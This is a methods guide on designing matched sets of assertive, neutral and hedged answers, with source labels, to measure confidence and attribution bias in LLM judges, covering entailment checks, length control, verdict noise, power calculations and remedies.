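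Datta and Baitalik asked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, to choose the "more correct" answer or declare a tie. When both answers gave the same correct fact, it should have declared a tie under that instruction, but it almost always chose the assertive one. The judge had accepted nearly all of the hedged answers as correct when it saw them alone, which weakens the objection that "probably Paris" is slightly less correct than "Paris" because it commits to less. Its preference would have been easy to defend if the question had been which answer was better, because confidence in a right answer also earns a better Brier score.

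Price and Stone asked students which adviser they would hire and how many stocks an adviser got right. The choice of adviser is partly a matter of taste, since a client might reasonably want someone decisive. But the number an adviser got right is a matter of fact, so confidence should not have affected the students' answers to that question.

A judge asked which answer is more helpful can reasonably consider tone. Someone who asks for the capital of France gains nothing from "I think", and an angry explanation may be harder to learn from than a calm one with the same content. But claims about helpfulness can be tested on readers. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people answered correctly more often when some of the AI's answers expressed first-person doubt than when none did. A judge that always rated the version without doubt as more helpful would have been wrong about those readers.

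## How to build and check a new matched answer set

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an LLM judge gives correct answers lower scores when they sound unsure, and whether its scores change when an answer seems to come from a person or an AI. The set could have 100 factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The experimenter writes an assertive, a neutral and a hedged version of each answer. Each version appears four times, once with no label and once each with a placebo label, a human label and an AI label. That makes 100 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 2,400 items. The labels don't change the answer text, so the experimenter has to write and check only 600 texts.

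These are the six texts for one question, "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Wording | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | I am certain that the capital of Australia is Canberra. | I am certain that the capital of Australia is Sydney. |
| Neutral | To answer your question, the capital of Australia is Canberra. | To answer your question, the capital of Australia is Sydney. |
| Hedged | I am unsure, but the capital of Australia is Canberra. | I am unsure, but the capital of Australia is Sydney. |

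The labels are "Source: a person", "Source: an AI" and, as the placebo, "Source: a file". The judge marks each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. It should be able to answer the questions correctly itself, because otherwise the writer's doubt is reasonable evidence that an answer may be wrong. The experimenter can check this by asking the judge the 100 questions directly and replacing any that it gets wrong.

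### Templates, inserted phrases and full rewrites

| Method | Control | Naturalness | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with a gap for the answer | High | Low, because the same sentences recur | One bad template spoils every answer built from it |
| Phrase inserted into an existing answer | Fairly high | Moderate | The phrase sounds like a refusal, contradicts the answer or adds length |
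| Full rewrite | Low | High | Corrected typos, lost details, stronger or weaker claims |

Templates are enough for answers about capital cities, as long as fluent readers approve them first. Without that check, faulty wording can produce misleading results, as faulty Hindi wording did in one pilot. Using several templates for each wording also keeps one odd sentence from deciding the result.

Only some hedges suit a factual answer. Kharchenko and colleagues list four kinds: lexical hedges ("I think"), modal qualifiers ("might"), approximators ("sort of") and uncertainty markers ("it seems like"). Modal qualifiers and approximators change the claim ("the capital is sort of Canberra"), so the example uses phrases that are separate from it.

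Long texts usually need full rewrites, but editing individual phrases afterwards can show which changes mattered. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, all six LLM reviewers gave the confident version of a paper the higher score more often than the hesitant one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7.0 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hesitant one. The two versions differed in hedges and in "boosters", words such as "clearly" that express certainty, so the researchers edited only those expressions and tested the results on three of the reviewers. The reviewers were mainly penalising doubt, since adding hedges to the confident papers lowered the scores from all three, while removing boosters had a significant effect only on Sonnet.

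### Checking that the facts match

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts that state the same facts entail each other, so a check has to test entailment in both directions. For the Australian example, a program can delete the opening phrase and confirm that the remaining sentences are identical.

Checking that a rewritten text keeps the original's meaning requires a model that estimates entailment. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used AlignScore, which scores entailment from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores from original to rewrite and from rewrite to original. Confident rewrites scored 0.965 and hesitant ones 0.895. When the researchers deleted hedges and boosters before comparing, the hesitant rewrites scored 0.935, so more than half of the gap came from the hedges. Without that step, the check would partly penalise the difference in stated confidence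 that the experimenter wants.

Rewrites can change the meaning of a passage even when average similarity scores are high. Macharla Vasu and colleagues print rewrites of passages from their own paper. Where one original sentence says that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content, the confident version says that it "preserves" the content, which turns a requirement into a finding. Another confident version changes "differ" to "invariably differ". Yet confident rewrites averaged 0.999 on a measure of similarity in meaning and 0.998 on one of shared vocabulary.

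People should therefore compare the versions too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Three annotators independently judged whether one sentence in each of 478 pairs claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which agreement fell below 75%. They also used different model families to write the edits, check them and judge the results, so that one family's weakness could not affect every stage.

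Some texts will fail, and a question is complete only if all six of its texts pass. If 5% of texts fail independently, about 74% of questions (0.95⁶) will be complete, so the experimenter would need to start with about 136 questions to end up with 100, or repair some of the failed texts.

A separate group of readers then checks whether the intended difference is noticeable. Each reader sees one text and says how sure the writer sounds and which city the writer names. The second question identifies hedged answers that people misread, as some participants in Wu and colleagues' study did.

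For long texts, it also helps to count phrases such as hedges. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment, the original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident rewrites had 0.8 and the hesitant rewrites had 13.6. The hesitant rewrites were much further from ordinary writing than the confident ones, so the experiment mostly measures the effect of heavy hedging.

### Extra words and length

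The neutral wording opens with a filler phrase because a hedge adds words as well as doubt. Suppose that correct answers get these average marks (the numbers are invented):

| Wording | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Plain, with no opening phrase | 9.4 |
| Neutral filler | 9.2 |
| Assertive | 9.1 |
| Hedged | 8.5 |

Hedged answers score 0.9 points lower than plain ones. Judging by the filler version, the extra words account for 0.2 points of that gap, which leaves 0.7 for the doubt. The plain version is not one of the set's three wordings, but adding it without labels takes only 200 more items.

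Filler that adds no claim is hard to write. Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", but these added claims that the evidence did not support. In 67.4% of the first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators saw a change in the strength of the claim. Three revisions of the prompt didn't solve the problem. A program that rejected padding containing banned phrases lowered the share to 10.9%, although the annotators still disagreed about whether an explanatory aside changes a claim.

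The opening phrases in the example all have four words. A program can and should confirm this, because answers don't always have their intended lengths. In *Judging the Judges*, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs for testing length bias. One passage of the paper still states that every judge preferred shorter answers, but in the corrected analysis, three of the five preferred longer ones.

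Correct and incorrect answers should not differ systematically in length either. Chen and colleagues found this fault in RewardBench, the test for reward models that Leng and colleagues used. Its makers had tried to ensure that models could not score well by always choosing the longer answer, but always choosing the shorter one is right on 59.7% of pairs. In the new set, always choosing the shorter answer should be right about half the time.

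### Presenting the items

A person who sees both the assertive and the hedged Canberra answer will guess what the experiment is about, so each person should see only one version of each question. The 24 versions of each question can go into 24 lists, one version per list, so that each list has 100 questions and four or five examples of every version. If each person marks a quarter of a list, getting ten marks for every item takes 960 people.

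Mixing labels within a list may also reveal the experiment's purpose. Showing each person only one label avoids that, but the experiment then needs more people because it compares labels across different people.

Randomizing the order of answers in pairwise tests helps expose careless participants. In the human check for *Judging the Judges*, one volunteer chose the first answer in all 30 pairs. Because the position of the formatted answer was random, the volunteer chose formatted text 14 times and plain prose 16 times, so this data could not create a false preference.

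LLM judges can mark every version as long as each call starts a new conversation. The experimenter should shuffle all the calls, including repeats, into one schedule, as Popov did. Then, if the provider changes the model halfway through, the change affects every version about equally.

The order of the answers can change the verdict in a pairwise test. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open-weight models judged 100 pairs. Repeating the pairs in the same order changed none of their verdicts, but swapping the two answers changed between 19 and 47 of them. A pairwise test of the Canberra answers therefore needs to counterbalance both order and label.

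Missing verdicts can also distort the results if they are more common for one version. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of one judge's replies contained no readable verdict, mostly because they ran past the length limit. Forcing replies into a fixed format nearly eliminated the problem.

The experimenter should also try a second prompt, because Yagubyan found that rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. A strong bias is less sensitive to wording. Sonnet's preference for confident papers held across three neutral versions of the reviewing prompt, with ratios between 7.4 and 9.0.

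### From marks to an effect

The question is the natural unit of analysis. For each question *i*, the experimenter averages the repeated marks and takes a paired difference:

*d*ᵢ = mean mark of the hedged answer − mean mark of the assertive answer

The estimated effect is the average of the 100 differences, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √100. If the differences average −0.4 with a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 0.10 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to −0.2.

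Each difference should combine all the repeats and labels for that question. Treating the four labelled copies of each question as separate questions would give 400 differences and could halve the standard error to 0.05, although the set has only 100 questions. When some marks are missing, a regression with an adjustment for each question serves the same purpose.

The experimenter calculates the effect separately for correct and incorrect answers, because a judge that rewards calibration should prefer the hedged version of an incorrect answer such as "Sydney". To find the label effects, the experimenter compares scores under the human and AI labels with scores under the placebo. Because the design pairs every wording with every label, the experimenter can also test whether hedging lowers the score more when the answer is labeled as an AI's than when it is labeled as a person's.

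For yes-or-no verdicts, the direction of each change matters. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) counts the changes in each direction separately and tests whether the two kinds are equally common. Suppose hedging turns 14 acceptances into rejections and 2 rejections into acceptances. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

A judge that gives every answer 8 out of 10 would show no bias, so a null result needs a further check. The gap between the judge's marks for correct and incorrect answers shows whether those marks depend on the content. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have.

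The set may also be too weak to reveal a bias. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found little difference between papers rewritten with features of native and non-native English. To test whether their rewrites could reveal a bias, they told the reviewers to give substantial weight to style. GPT-5.5 then scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, compared with 1.2 times under the ordinary prompt. The same check on the Canberra answers would mean telling the judge to mark down uncertain writers.

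### Verdicts that change on identical input

Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models judge the same pairs of answers repeatedly. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict for that pair. A minority of pairs produced most of this disagreement. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and the maximum was 56%.

That figure differs from the chance that two verdicts on the same pair disagree, which must lie between 13.6% and about 24%. It also includes any effect of answer order as well as repeat noise, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers from one trial to the next. At temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, the rate fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

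Ayyagari kept the order fixed and ran four newer judges ten times at temperature zero. The share of items on which two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because this noise rate varies so much between judges, an experimenter has to measure it for the judge in question instead of using a rate from another study.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how to separate an evaluator's ordinary inconsistency from the effect of a change. They reversed a marking scale, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5, and converted the marks back. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own mark 97.7% of the time when the scale stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 did so 86.2% of the time. When the scale was reversed, Gemma gave the same mark as before 80.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 81.9%. So reversing the scale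 lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4, although the two look equally reliable if only the reversed-scale figures are compared.

The experimenter should repeat both versions, because noise can differ between them. If a judge accepts one version with probability *p* and the other with probability *r*, then

- chance that the verdicts on the two versions differ = *p*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)
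- chance that two verdicts on the same version differ = 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*r*(1 − *r*)
- first chance minus the average of the other two = (*p* − *r*)²

Suppose a judge accepts the neutral "Sydney" 60% of the time and the assertive one 90% of the time. Its verdicts on the two versions differ 42% of the time. Repeated verdicts on the same version differ 48% of the time for the neutral one and 18% for the assertive one, an average of 33%. The verdicts therefore differ 9 percentage points more often between versions than within them. Subtracting only the neutral version's 48% would give −6 points and hide the 30-point rise in acceptance.

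Because the excess is a square, a change in acceptance rate from 60% to 50% leaves an excess of just 1%. The paired difference in acceptance rates is therefore a better measure of the average effect. The excess is useful when acceptance rates shift in opposite directions on different questions, as they did across Popov's documents, because those shifts cancel in the average but not in the squares.

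### How many repeats

Popov chose the number of repeats with a standard formula for the number of marks each label needs:

*n* = *k*σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of repeated marks, and Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. For a 5% significance level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ (90% power), *z*₂ is 1.28. A pilot with another model gave σ = 0.536, and Popov set Δ at 0.1 points. Without *k*, the formula gives 0.536² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.1² ≈ 302.

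The factor *k* depends on the comparison. A single label's average counts as 1, an average of two labels as 1/2 and an average of three as 1/3, because averaging over more labels reduces noise. Popov had four documents, so each needed a quarter of the total.

| Comparison | *k* | Marks per label | Repeats per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels with two | 1/3 + 1/2 | 252 | 63 |
| One label with two | 1 + 1/2 | 453 | 114 |
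| One label with one | 1 + 1 | 604 | 151 |

Popov gives 152 for the last row, probably because of rounding, and used that number throughout.

With the same inputs, the new set needs far fewer repeats for its main comparisons. Two marks per item are enough to compare the human and AI labels, since each label appears on 600 texts. Two are also enough to compare hedged with assertive wording on correct answers, since each wording appears on 400 items.

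It is harder to test whether a hedge lowers an answer's marks more when the answer is attributed to an AI than when it is attributed to a person. The test compares four groups of 100 correct answers, so *k* = 4 and each group needs 1,208 marks, or 13 per item. Marking the whole set at that rate takes 31,200 calls, which would cost roughly $60 to $100 at the prices in Popov's two studies.

The formula covers only the noise in repeated marks. It does not account for the possibility that a label helps some documents and hurts others, which more repeats can't average out. Popov found that this document-specific bias had a standard deviation of 0.22 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5, which gives about 0.31 for the difference between two labels. With four documents, this adds a standard error of 0.31 / √4 ≈ 0.16 to any conclusion about documents in general. Even with unlimited repeats, such a study could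 reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 points or more. With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.03 and the smallest detectable effect is about 0.1.

Adding questions is therefore usually more useful than adding repeats. Similarly, Ayyagari found that the precision of model rankings depended more on the choice of prompts than on the judge's inconsistency.

### Testing remedies

A finished set can also show whether a remedy reduces the bias. *Judging the Judges* compares nine strategies, including a plain prompt, on five judges from 2024 and 2025. The others include a scoring guide, written reasoning before the verdict, a reference answer, and votes over several calls or models. Another strategy is to show each pair in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict, and one combines both orders with written reasoning and the scoring guide.

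The table compares that combination with the plain prompt. Agreement is the share of the judge's 400 verdicts that match people's. Length preference is measured on 50 pairs of answers that differ in length but contain the same number of facts. It is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combination | Length preference, plain prompt | Length preference, combination |
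|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

Agreement with people rose for four of the judges, but those four also shifted towards longer answers. Claude's preference for formatted text over plain prose with the same content rose too, from 0.68 to 0.73. A remedy can evidently make a judge agree with people more often without reducing its bias.

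Part of the higher agreement may come from ties. People called 24% of the 400 pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combination. On another test, where one answer was always better, showing pairs in both orders lowered every judge's accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points because some correct verdicts became ties.

Written reasoning alone reduced the preference for formatted text from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the nine strategies was tested on stated confidence, and success with formatting may not carry over to it. In EMBER, written reasoning increased one judge's penalty for hedged correct answers when the judge had a reference.

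The experimenter could try several remedies on 50 of the new set's questions, then test the best one on the other 50 to guard against picking a remedy that did well by luck. *Judging the Judges* made 20 comparisons of agreement with the plain prompt. Five were significant on their own, and three remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. A successful remedy should shrink the gap between the assertive and hedged "Canberra" while keeping the gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney".
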